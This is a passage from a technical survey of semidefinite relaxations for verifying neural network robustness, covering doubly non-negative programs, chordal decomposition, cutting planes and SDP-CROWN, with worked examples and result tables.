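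The example with two ReLUs shows how this goes wrong. Let m be the amount by which x₃ exceeds its input, m = x₃ − x₁ − x₂. A real ReLU has x₃m = 0. The solution that reached 1 + √2 has these columns:

| | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | m | x₃m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First column | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 0.207 | 0.25 |
| Second column | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Neither column satisfies x₃m = 0. The two errors cancel, so the program accepts them.

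The cancellation is possible only because m is negative in the second column. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into an exact formulation. It replaces each neuron with two non-negative numbers, its positive part λ⁺ (the ReLU's output) and its negative part λ⁻ (called m above), with λ⁺λ⁻ = 0. A slack variable, the non-negative distance to the limit, turns each inequality into an equation. The formulation then requires X to be completely positive, meaning that it has a factor Y with no negative entries and any number of columns.

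If no entry of Y is negative, the products λ⁺λ⁻ from different columns cannot cancel. Their sum is zero only if each product is zero, so every column satisfies every ReLU constraint.

The columns must also obey the network's linear equations. For this, Brown and colleagues impose each equation twice, once as it stands and once squared. Suppose the equation is wᵀλ = b, and column k holds the values λₖ and has the entry ξₖ in the row for the constant 1. The total squared error over the columns is

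Σ(wᵀλₖ − bξₖ)² = b² − 2b·b + b² = 0.

The first term uses the squared equation, the second uses the original one, and the third uses the fact that the ξₖ² sum to 1. A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so each column satisfies the equation. This argument does not need non-negative entries, so it also works for an ordinary semidefinite program.

The completely positive program therefore has the same optimum as the verification problem. It is convex, and its only nonlinear constraint is that the matrix be completely positive, but it is no easier to solve. Even deciding whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

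### The doubly non-negative relaxation

A completely positive matrix is doubly non-negative, meaning that it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. Requiring only these two properties gives a relaxation that is again a semidefinite program. Every doubly non-negative matrix with up to four rows is completely positive. Larger ones need not have a non-negative factor, so a relaxation gap can return. Brown and colleagues note that this relaxation is the first in a sequence of increasingly tight semidefinite relaxations, but the later ones grow quickly in size.

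In the two-ReLU example, both m and 1 + x₂ are non-negative for every permitted input. But the columns in the table above give their product the value 0.207 − 0.5 = −0.293, so the doubly non-negative relaxation excludes that solution. Adding this one constraint and its mirror image for x₄ lowers the bound from 2.41 to √10 − 1, about 2.16, where the true maximum is 2. Requiring all the other products of neuron parts and slacks to be non-negative does not lower it any further. (Brown and colleagues also split the inputs into positive and negative parts, which might.)

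They tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons and one output. They used an exact mixed-integer solver to find each network's true minimum output. The relaxation was often exact, while the one by Raghunathan and colleagues never was and had a median error orders of magnitude larger.

They also removed one group of constraints at a time. Relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000 without the condition on negative entries, and from 63 to 40,000 without the squared network equations. These figures exaggerate how much the usual relaxations lose by omitting those constraints, because the reduced programs had no lower or upper bounds on the neurons. The published relaxations omit some of the same constraints but include neuron bounds, and their errors were considerably smaller.

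### A rank-2 solver and its missing multipliers

The doubly non-negative program has a larger matrix than the usual relaxation, because each neuron takes up two rows, and it also constrains every entry of that matrix. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the Burer–Monteiro factorisation to it, with a two-column factor Y. Each row of Y is a vector in the plane, and the new condition requires that no two rows form an angle of more than 90°. They ran KNITRO, a general nonlinear solver, from the neuron values at the midpoint of the input set.

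The multipliers are then no longer unique, which complicates the optimality test. If a ReLU is off, its positive part is zero, and the corresponding row of Y may be zero too. Every entry in that row of X is then zero, and each gives a tight constraint, meaning one that holds with equality. The gradients of these constraints involve only the two numbers in the zero row of Y, so at most two are linearly independent. On the 10-neuron networks, X has about 30 rows, and at least 10 of them are zero when the solution describes a real run. This gives more than 200 tight constraints on about 60 unknowns.

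KNITRO returns one set of multipliers out of infinitely many. If S has a negative eigenvalue for that set, another set may still pass the test. Zhang and colleagues therefore maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S over all multipliers that have the correct signs, satisfy SY = 0, and are zero for every inequality that is not tight. This is a convex problem. If the maximum is zero or more, the factorised solution is optimal for the doubly non-negative relaxation.

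Numerical solvers satisfy SY = 0 only approximately, so the researchers allow a small error in this equation and in complementary slackness for the inequality constraints. The tolerance need not affect soundness, because weak duality does not require SY to be zero. The objective at Y may differ slightly from the dual value, and a verifier should report the dual value.

Zhang and colleagues say that a failed search for multipliers proves the solution is not optimal if the program satisfies a suitable condition, such as Slater's condition. In its usual form, Slater's condition requires strict feasibility, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* found that the standard relaxation tends to lose this property in deep networks. The doubly non-negative program is never strictly feasible, because imposing each network equation together with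 its square forces every feasible matrix to have a zero eigenvalue. Rewriting the program in fewer variables may restore strict feasibility, but for the program as written, a failed search could also mean that no exact multipliers exist.

### Results on networks with a few dozen neurons

On 100 random networks of the size Brown and colleagues used, the rank-2 solution matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases, and the search confirmed that each of these was optimal. Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 random networks of each shape, varying either the width of a single hidden layer or the number of four-neuron hidden layers. The solver reached the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the shape.

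The relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances. Nearly all the misses were therefore local optima of the factorised problem, and using more columns might have avoided them. The staircase does not yet cover this case because its rule for adding columns relies on unique multipliers. The researchers leave an extension to future work.

The search never certified a suboptimal solution. In 0.075 per cent of cases, it failed to certify a solution that matched the exact answer, because the interior-point solver running the search ran out of time.

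The timings come from an artificial family of networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs, in which all weights are 1 and all biases are 0. The factorised solver was slower than an interior-point solver on the smallest networks, but its time grew roughly in proportion to k, while the interior-point solver's time rose steeply. At k = 11, with 121 hidden neurons, the interior-point solver ran out of memory. This test is weak evidence of how the solvers perform in practical certification, because the permitted set was a single input, so one forward pass gives the answer.

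The scalable part of the method also provides no certificate. The search for multipliers is another semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the original. Zhang and colleagues solved it with an interior-point method, so a complete run would hit the memory limit that the factorisation was meant to avoid. They say they chose the interior-point method for validation. Any multipliers that pass the test are sufficient, so a less computationally demanding method could stop as soon as it finds some. A first-order method like SDP-FO is a natural candidate because it already, in effect, maximises a smallest eigenvalue and can repair a slightly negative one.

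Until someone builds such a search, the choice between the two kinds of solver depends on what happens when a run fails. SDP-FO always ends with a valid bound, though perhaps a loose one. The rank-2 solver aims at a tighter relaxation and usually finds its optimum on tiny networks, but without suitable multipliers its answer is only a guess at the bound. SDP-FO is therefore more useful to someone who needs a proof, provided its bound is tight enough to certify robustness.

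Larger networks will also make the factorised solve itself harder. For a network with 10,000 activations, Y would need more than 20,000 rows, since each neuron takes two. Y would have only about 40,000 entries, but requiring every entry of X to be nonnegative would impose some 200 million constraints. A solver could start with a small subset of these and add violated constraints as it goes, as active-set methods for linear relaxations do, and its dual bounds would remain valid.

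## Smaller and fewer semidefinite programs

Some researchers keep the interior-point solver and give it smaller or fewer semidefinite programs, instead of solving the large program with a first-order or low-rank method. They split the program's matrix into blocks, delete neurons that don't need relaxing, and cover all the wrong classes in one solve.

### Splitting the matrix by layer

The lifted matrix X has an entry for every pair of neurons, but the constraints link each layer only to the next, and the objective uses only the last hidden layer. An entry that links layers 2 and 7, for example, matters only because X must be positive semidefinite. A solver can leave such entries blank as long as values that make X positive semidefinite are guaranteed to exist.

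For a feed-forward network, it is enough to check overlapping blocks, each containing the constant 1 and two consecutive layers. Suppose every block is positive semidefinite and neighbouring blocks agree on the entries they share. Each block is then a table of dot products, so it assigns a vector to each of its neurons. Two neighbouring blocks may assign different vectors to the layer they share, but those vectors have the same dot products, so rotating or reflecting one block's vectors makes them match the other's on that layer. Doing this block by block gives one set of vectors for the whole network, and their dot products give the missing matrix entries.

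Zheng and colleagues give a small example with one blank:

(2, 1, ?), (1, 0.5, 1), (?, 1, 2).

Both 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal are positive semidefinite. Putting 0 in the blank gives a matrix with a negative eigenvalue, but putting 2 there gives a positive semidefinite matrix of rank one.

The argument can fail when the links form a loop. For example, suppose the dot products around a loop of four unit vectors must be 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each condition can be met on its own, but unit vectors with dot product 1 are equal, so the first three conditions make all four vectors equal and rule out the −1. A pattern of links is chordal if every loop of four or more nodes has a link between two nodes that aren't neighbours in the loop. Zheng and colleagues credit Grone and others (1984) with the proof that blocks are enough for every chordal pattern. Splitting a matrix into these blocks is called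 chordal decomposition.

A chain of layers has a chordal sparsity pattern, so splitting the semidefinite constraint into smaller blocks does not change the relaxation's optimum. A connection that skips two or more layers creates a loop, so the solver needs larger blocks.

In a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, counting the input, the single matrix has 1,001 rows and each of the nine blocks has 201. If the work grows with the cube of the number of rows, the blocks take about 14 times less work in total, since 1,001³ is about 1 billion and 9 × 201³ is about 73 million. On MNIST, with nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, the reduction is only about a factor of 6 because the first block has to hold all 784 pixels.

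The split also adds 41,200 equations, because two copies of 5,150 entries must agree at each of the eight overlaps. A solver that treated these equations as one dense system would lose the whole saving. Merging blocks so that each covers three layers halves the number of equations to 20,600, but reduces the cubic saving from a factor of 14 to about 8.6. The solver COSMO, described in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022), merges blocks automatically.

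Dual certificates can also be split, because the dual matrix S has zeros wherever two layers are not neighbours and is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite blocks. If the solver supplies those blocks, a proof checker can factorise nine matrices of 201 rows instead of one of 1,001. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, proved that the split is exact for DeepSDP, a related relaxation that also covers activation functions such as the sigmoid. Their result also covers properties that compare the output with the input, which close the chain of layers into a loop. Including the last layer in every block is one way to make such a loop chordal.

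### Cuts from the triangle and from products

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) combined the layer blocks with the chord from the triangle relaxation. The resulting bound is at least as tight as the bound from either the triangle program or the original semidefinite program.

The chord also makes it possible to drop neurons from the semidefinite program. If a ReLU's input z lies between −4 and 0, its output is always 0, but at z = −2 the semidefinite constraints for that ReLU alone allow an output of up to 0.41. The chord forces the output to 0, so the neuron's row can be removed. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the semidefinite program without chords verified fewer images than the triangle program at three of the perturbation sizes.

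*Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2022) adds cuts made by multiplying two valid inequalities. If two neurons x and y lie between 0 and 1 and both equal 0.2 in the relaxed solution, the semidefinite constraints allow the entry for their product to be as low as −0.12. Multiplying x ≥ 0 by y ≥ 0 gives xy ≥ 0, which is linear in the entries of X and rules out negative values.

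Two neighbouring layers of 100 neurons have 30,000 cuts of the kind that Lan and colleagues use. They first solve the program with 10 per cent of these cuts, starting with the neuron pairs that have the largest weights, and increase this to 20 per cent only if the bound is inconclusive. In their tests on random networks, the first 20 per cent gave most of the improvement.

Some product constraints are redundant. Let m be the amount by which a ReLU's output exceeds its input. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) shows that one family of these constraints, which in effect requires m² ≥ 0, already follows from X being positive semidefinite. Lan and colleagues say that X being positive semidefinite also makes the product of m for two different neurons nonnegative, but this is wrong in general. In the earlier two-ReLU solution with value 1 + √2,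 the entry for that product is −0.207. The doubly non-negative relaxation includes this constraint.

### Results on MNIST networks

The table gives results for the first 100 MNIST test images. A network's name, such as 9×100, gives the number of layers and their width. The times are averages per image from Batten and colleagues, who timed the single-matrix program on three images per network.

| Network | Triangle (%) | Layered (%) | Layered with product cuts (%) | Attack bound (%) | Single matrix (s) | Layered (s) |
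|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 65 | 91 | 94 | 94 | 3,974 | 160 |
| MLP-LP | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2,453 | 12 |
| MLP-SDP | 35 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 17,726 | 3,392 |
| 6×100 | 21 | 75 | 90 | 91 | 2,456 | 545 |
| 9×100 | 18 | 35 | 70 | 86 | 2,386 | 470 |
| 6×200 | 30 | 92 | – | 96 | 16,030 | 2,133 |
| 9×200 | 27 | 42 | – | 91 | 19,698 | 1,874 |

The largest speed-up, about 200 times on MLP-LP, must come mainly from deleting inactive neurons, because that network has one hidden layer and therefore only one layer block. On the four deeper networks, the layered program was 4.5 to 10.5 times as fast as the single-matrix program.

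The equations between blocks are essential for tightness. Batten and colleagues also tried a version that matches only the neurons' values across blocks and ignores their products. It took 31 seconds per image on the 6×100 network but verified only 24 per cent of images, barely more than the triangle relaxation.

Going from six layers to nine cut the layered relaxation's verified share from 75 to 35 per cent at width 100 and from 92 to 42 per cent at width 200. On the nine-layer network of width 200, a linear method with stronger cuts than the triangle relaxation verified more, at 52.8 per cent. SDP-FO verified no images on any of the four deeper networks within its iteration limit, although Batten and colleagues found it very sensitive to its settings.

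Product cuts recovered much of the loss. The 70 per cent on 9×100 is above the 62.0 per cent reported for β-CROWN, but it depends on good layer bounds. With plain interval arithmetic, the figure was 56 per cent. The cuts raised the average time on this network from 7,119 to 10,800 seconds per image. These times are not comparable with those in the table because Lan and colleagues prepared the programs with different software.

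They also report that the semidefinite program certified 82 per cent on a network with about 10,000 neurons, compared with 0 per cent for a linear program. But interval arithmetic alone certified 80 per cent, because the network was trained with interval bounds, so the semidefinite program added only about 2 points. On a related network tested at ε = 0.3, it raised the certified share from 22 to 26 per cent, which equals the attack bound.

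Two later methods tighten the layered program further. *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) adds a non-convex constraint to each block and handles it by solving a series of convex programs of about the original size. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio) combines cuts based on eigenvectors with branch and bound, which can close the relaxation gap completely.

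### One program for all the wrong classes

All these methods still solve a separate program for each wrong class, up to 99 per image on CIFAR-100. In July 2026, Boyer and colleagues proposed a single program for all of them. It has a selector variable βⱼ for each wrong class j. Each selector is 0 or 1, and they sum to 1. The objective becomes

maximise (β₁ · logit 1 + β₂ · logit 2 + …) − right logit.

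Boyer and colleagues prove that the maximum of this exact quadratic problem equals the largest of the per-class maxima. For any input, it is optimal to select the wrong class with the highest logit, so maximising over inputs and selectors together finds the worst class.

They prove no such equality for the semidefinite relaxation. The joint relaxation can't be tighter than the worst single-class relaxation with the same neuron constraints, because the optimal matrix for the worst class can be extended to a feasible point of the joint program with the same value. The extension gives that class's selector the same row as the constant 1 and sets the other selectors to zero. It is feasible provided the logits lie within their computed bounds.

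The joint relaxation can be looser than the single-class programs, though. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the two wrong logits are x₁ and x₂, and the right logit is 1.2. The single-class programs prove this network safe by bounding each wrong logit by 1. If the joint program requires only βⱼ² = βⱼ, β₁β₂ = 0 and β₁ + β₂ = 1, then β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ can reach √2 ≈ 1.41, which exceeds the right logit. At this value, each selector βⱼ is ½ and each product βⱼxⱼ is about 0.71. Multiplying βⱼ ≥ 0 by 1 − xⱼ ≥ 0 gives the cut βⱼxⱼ ≤ βⱼ, which brings the bound back to 1. Boyer and colleagues include cuts of this kind, but there is no theorem that they always make the joint bound equal to the largest single-class bound.

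### Removing stable neurons

A neuron is stable if its bounds show that its ReLU is always off or always on. Batten and colleagues delete the neurons that are always off. Boyer and colleagues also remove those that are always on, except in the last hidden layer, by writing each as a linear function of the previous layer. If each of two layers has 30 undecided neurons and 30 that are always on, this reduces their block from 121 rows to 61 and the work, which is cubic in the number of rows, by a factor of about 8.

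The substitution creates products between non-neighbouring layers, which have no entries in the blocks. Boyer and colleagues replace each such product with linear upper and lower bounds based on the ranges of the two neurons. The program stays sound but becomes looser. In their tests, this pruning cut the joint program's running time by more than 60 per cent when always-on neurons outnumbered undecided ones by at least 1.5 to 1.

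The next table compares the joint program with single-class programs run on the same machine. Each cell gives the number of images certified out of those classified correctly, and the average time per image.

| Network | Layered | Layered with 10% of product cuts | Joint program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100, MNIST | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
| 9×200, MNIST | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
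| CIFAR-100 network | 72,136 s (one image) | 92,776 s (one image) | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

With ten classes, the joint program was slower than the plain layered one on both networks. It certified more images than the layered program on 9×200, where its lower overhead allowed it to use 60 per cent of the product cuts. On 9×100 it used all the product cuts but certified fewer images, so the losses from pruning and from combining the classes must have outweighed the benefit of the cuts. The single-class programs gained nothing from using 10 per cent of the cuts, unlike in the tests by Lan and colleagues.

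With 100 classes, the joint program was about 35 times as fast as the layered one, though the layered method's time comes from a single image. In a separate test with 5 to 67 classes, the joint program's time stayed roughly constant while the single-class method's time rose steeply. The certified share, 121 out of 139, is a weaker result than the speed because the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and ε was 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

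The selectors also cause a numerical problem. Their constraints force the square of 1 − β₁ − β₂ − … to be zero, so every feasible matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Eliminating one selector, which the others determine, would remove this zero eigenvalue.

### When the feasible set loses its interior

In a deep network, the relaxation may lose strict feasibility, which means that none of its feasible matrices are positive definite (with all eigenvalues above zero). An interior-point method then has no such matrices to move through. The primal and dual optima may also differ, so the solver may never confirm that it has finished. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, by Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, measures how the problem grows with depth.

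For each verification program, they computed the highest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix. The program has an interior exactly when this value is positive. For this computation, they used networks with 20 neurons per layer, MNIST images shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, and a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. They then tested ordinary double-precision solving on full-size images, with 50 problems at each depth. The last four columns of the table below give the percentage solved.

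| Layers | Highest smallest eigenvalue (average) | Single matrix | Layered | ReLU equations loosened by 0.01 | Inner-layer bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 98 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 0 | 78 | 100 |
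| 16 | – | 0 | 0 | 24 | 66 |

Up to eight layers, every two extra layers made the eigenvalue 12 to 23 times smaller. The negative values must be numerical errors, because every real input gives a feasible matrix and the true value is therefore at least zero. Errors of that size could hide a tiny positive value, so the measurements don't show whether the interior disappears or just keeps shrinking, but a double-precision solver fails in both cases.

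Ueda and colleagues identify two causes. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, the bound constraint forces its squared entry on the matrix's diagonal to be zero, so the matrix can't be positive definite. They delete such neurons beforehand. They argue that inactive neurons missed by this step cause the same problem, but their proof holds only if the computed bound itself is zero.

The other cause is small weights. The ReLU equation x² = xz implies that the matrix's diagonal entry for x² is at most its entry for z². If the weights and bias that produce z are small, both entries are small. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix can't exceed any diagonal entry, so a single such neuron can make it close to zero. This explains why the interior is thin but doesn't prove that it's empty.

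Of the five remedies they tried, removing the bounds on inner layers worked best. Loosening the ReLU equations also helped but weakened the bound more. Two ways of rescaling the problem made little difference, as did replacing the ReLU with a leaky version, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

Removing the inner-layer bounds barely changed the optimum in their tests, but they could measure this only on problems that every method solved, which excludes most of the deep networks. Removing the bounds may do much more harm on larger networks, since Raghunathan and colleagues could certify few images without them. A verifier that leaves the bounds out of the program can still use them afterwards to repair the dual point.

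Facial reduction, a standard technique, restores a program's interior by rewriting it in fewer variables. Ueda and colleagues did not try it, because it requires solving more semidefinite programs, which may also be unstable. They expect a missing interior to cause even more trouble for first-order methods, but they did not test any.

MOSEK often returns an answer anyway, as the results on nine-layer networks from Batten, Lan and Boyer and their colleagues show. Ueda and colleagues avoided it because its tolerances permit small constraint violations. They saw equations off by about 10⁻⁶, and its settings can allow slightly negative eigenvalues. A bound from such a run is proven only after the dual point is rigorously repaired.

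## Semidefinite bounds in closed form inside bound propagation

The semidefinite methods described so far run an iterative solver on a program that spans the whole network. A program that covers only one layer's ReLUs can be simple enough to solve in closed form, and bound propagation can then use the resulting formula at every layer. SDP-CROWN, published by Chiu and colleagues in 2025, uses this approach to certify against l2 attacks, for which ordinary bound propagation gives surprisingly loose bounds.

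### The box around an l2 ball

The last step of the backward pass is exact. At the network's input, the verifier has a linear function, whose minimum over an l2 ball of radius ε is its value at the centre minus ε times the Euclidean norm of its weights. The bounds become loose earlier in the pass, at the ReLUs. The straight line that replaces a ReLU must hold for every input the ReLU may receive, and bound propagation describes those inputs with one interval per neuron, so the intervals of a layer form a box.

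If the true inputs to a layer of n ReLUs fill a ball, the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 neurons. In the ball, a neuron can reach its limit only if the others stay at their central values, but in the box every neuron can be at its limit at once. The lines that bound each ReLU therefore have to hold for combinations of inputs that no permitted image produces. Better slopes cannot fix this, because α-CROWN can already find the best slopes for the box.

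### A semidefinite dual solved by hand

Suppose the backward pass has reached a layer whose ReLU inputs z₁, …, zₙ lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius R. The objective is a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs, with weights c₁, …, cₙ, and bound propagation has already chosen a slope gᵢ for each neuron. The verifier needs an offset h such that

c₁ReLU(z₁) + … + cₙReLU(zₙ) ≥ g₁z₁ + … + gₙzₙ + h

everywhere in the ball. The best h is the minimum, over the ball, of the left side minus the linear terms on the right.

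Write uᵢ for the output of ReLU i and vᵢ for the amount by which the output exceeds the input. Neither is negative, and their product is zero. The quantity to minimise becomes the sum of (cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ over all neurons. The semidefinite relaxation replaces uᵢ² and vᵢ² with new variables Uᵢ and Vᵢ and requires the matrix

(1, uᵢ, vᵢ), (uᵢ, Uᵢ, 0), (vᵢ, 0, Vᵢ)

to be positive semidefinite. A 3 × 3 matrix per neuron is enough because neither the objective nor the ball constraint contains a product of two different neurons. Only the ball constraint links the neurons.

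The dual has one multiplier λ for the ball and one multiplier μᵢ for each neuron. To shorten the formulas, let aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ and bᵢ = gᵢ + λẑᵢ. The dual then requires two 2 × 2 matrices per neuron to be positive semidefinite:

(μᵢ, aᵢ − sᵢ), (aᵢ − sᵢ, λ)  and  (μᵢ, bᵢ − tᵢ), (bᵢ − tᵢ, λ).

Here sᵢ and tᵢ are the non-negative multipliers for uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries and its determinant are non-negative, so the conditions are μᵢλ ≥ (aᵢ − sᵢ)² and μᵢλ ≥ (bᵢ − tᵢ)².

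The dual objective falls as μᵢ grows, so μᵢ should be as small as these conditions allow. If aᵢ is positive, choosing sᵢ = aᵢ cancels it, and the same goes for bᵢ and tᵢ. Only negative values matter, and the smallest possible μᵢ is φᵢ²/λ, where φᵢ is the smallest of aᵢ, bᵢ and 0. The offset is then

h = −½[λ(R² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)/λ].

The only remaining unknown is λ, a single number for the whole layer, whereas a full semidefinite program has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. Every positive λ gives a feasible dual point and therefore a valid bound.

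The formula can also be checked without matrices. Inside the ball, ‖z − ẑ‖² − R² is never positive, so adding λ/2 times this quantity to the objective cannot raise it. The new objective splits into a separate quadratic function for each neuron, and adding their minima gives h.

SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN and replaces the offset at each layer with this formula. Gradient ascent then improves the slopes and the values of λ together, using 300 steps in the published tests.

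### Two ReLUs on the unit disc

A small example of the gain comes from bounding −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from below on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The true minimum is −√2, about −1.414, at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2.

Each input lies between −1 and 1, so the chord gives −ReLU(x) ≥ −x/2 − ½. Adding this bound for the two inputs gives −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1. On the disc, −x₁/2 − x₂/2 is at least −0.707, so bound propagation returns a lower bound of −1.707.

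SDP-CROWN keeps both slopes at −½. Both cᵢ − gᵢ and gᵢ equal −½, so φ₁ = φ₂ = −½ and the offset is

h = −½(λ + 1/(2λ)).

At λ = 1 this is −0.75, which is better than −1. The best choice, λ = 1/√2, gives −0.707, and the bound becomes −1.414, which is exact.

The difference grows with the number of neurons. For the same sum over 100 ReLUs on the unit ball, the chords give an offset of −50 and a bound of −55, while SDP-CROWN gives an offset of −5 and a bound of −10, which is again exact.

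### The scope of the theorem

Chiu and colleagues prove their tightness results for one layer of ReLUs and a ball centred at zero. For given slopes, the best possible offset is then −R times the Euclidean length of (φ₁, …, φₙ). Bound propagation's offset is −R times the sum of the absolute values of the same numbers. That sum is at most √n times the Euclidean length, so the offset improves by a factor of at most √n. The factor is √n when all the φᵢ are equal, and there is no gain when only one of them is non-zero. The theorem proves that √n is an upper bound on the improvement, although one passage of the paper describes the improvement as "at least" a factor of √n.

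In a real network the centre is rarely zero, and the new offset can then be worse than the old one. For a single ReLU with weight −1 and an input between −1 and 3, so that ẑ = 1 and R = 2, the chord gives −ReLU(z) ≥ −¾z − ¾, and the resulting bound of −3 is exact. With the same slope, SDP-CROWN's best offset is −0.875, at λ = ¼, which loosens the bound to −3.125. Both offsets are valid, so a verifier can keep the larger one. An extension in the same paper adds the chords to the semidefinite program as constraints, which restores the offset to −0.75 in this example. Another extension replaces the ball with an axis-aligned ellipsoid.

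### Balls in deeper layers

The formula needs a ball around the inputs to every layer. The simplest choice centres it on the values that the original image produces. Its radius is ε times the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two points. (The paper's formula for the centre multiplies the weight matrices and leaves out the ReLUs between them. Taken literally, that ball could miss the true values whenever a ReLU is off.)

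Chiu and colleagues give an example of a small three-layer network where SDP-CROWN improves the bound from −2 to −√2, the true minimum. The gain depends on their using interval arithmetic to compute the ranges of the ReLU inputs. Using backward passes instead narrows the second layer's ranges from [−2, 2] to [−√2, √2], and plain bound propagation then reaches −√2 as well.

### Results on networks with small Lipschitz constants

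The main experiments used 200 test images per network. To get networks with small Lipschitz constants, Chiu and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then trained a new one from scratch to imitate its outputs while penalising the new network's spectral norms. The table gives percentages of images. The "Lipschitz product" column is a simple baseline that certifies an image if its margin is large enough compared with ε times the product of all the spectral norms.

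| Network | l2 radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 1.0 | 1.5 | 38 | 29 | 32.5 | 54 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 0 | 17 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 7.5 | 20 | 39 | 49 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 0 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 24.5 | 36 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 47 |
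| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 6 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 46 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 2.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

ConvLarge for CIFAR-10 is the largest network, with 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons, counting the input pixels. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5 per cent of images in an average of 73 seconds each. BICCOS, which adds branch and bound and cutting planes to bound propagation, verified 6 per cent and took 282 seconds. The radius of 8/255 is small, letting an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or spread a change of the same Euclidean length over the whole image.

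The retraining explains much of SDP-CROWN's lead over bound propagation. The Lipschitz product takes about a second or less to compute per network, yet it verified more images than α-CROWN on all nine networks and more than any branch-and-bound verifier on eight. SDP-CROWN's lead over the Lipschitz product, which ranges from 2.5 to 16.5 points, is a fairer measure of what the semidefinite formula adds. The retrained CIFAR-10 networks classify only 51 to 74 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

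On the MNIST MLP, the smallest network, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5 per cent of images in 2.5 seconds each, fewer than the 41 per cent that the branch-and-bound method GCP-CROWN verified in 173 seconds each. The low-rank semidefinite solver BM-Full verified a reported 53 per cent. The paper compares SDP-CROWN with a full semidefinite relaxation only on this network. Its main evidence that SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of such methods is therefore that its results on the other networks are only 3 to 10 points below the attack bound.

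### Geometric loss and functional loss

Chiu and colleagues later presented affine-image SDP-CROWN, a version for networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation. They attribute the looseness of earlier methods to two causes, which they call geometric loss and functional loss.

Geometric loss comes from enclosing the ReLU inputs in a larger, simpler set. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted, and SDP-CROWN encloses it in a ball or an untilted ellipsoid. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns the unit disc into a tilted ellipse with half-axes 2.618 and 0.382 and an area of 3.1. The smallest disc around that ellipse has an area of 21.5, the untilted ellipse from SDP-CROWN's rule has an area of 19.4, and the smallest box has an area of 12.6.

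Most of the added area is in the ellipse's narrow direction. After rescaling the coordinates, the untilted ellipse is too wide in that direction by a factor equal to the condition number of the rescaled matrix, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. That ratio is 6.2 here and has no upper limit in general.

Functional loss comes from restricting the linear bounds the verifier may use on the set. SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, where they are meant for a box, and adapts only the offset to the ball. In the earlier example with one ReLU and inputs between −1 and 3, the inherited slope of −¾ led to a bound of −3.125. A slope of −⅔ with λ = 1/6 gives an offset of −1 and the exact bound of −3. The new version therefore optimises the slopes freely.

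### The dense matrix constraint

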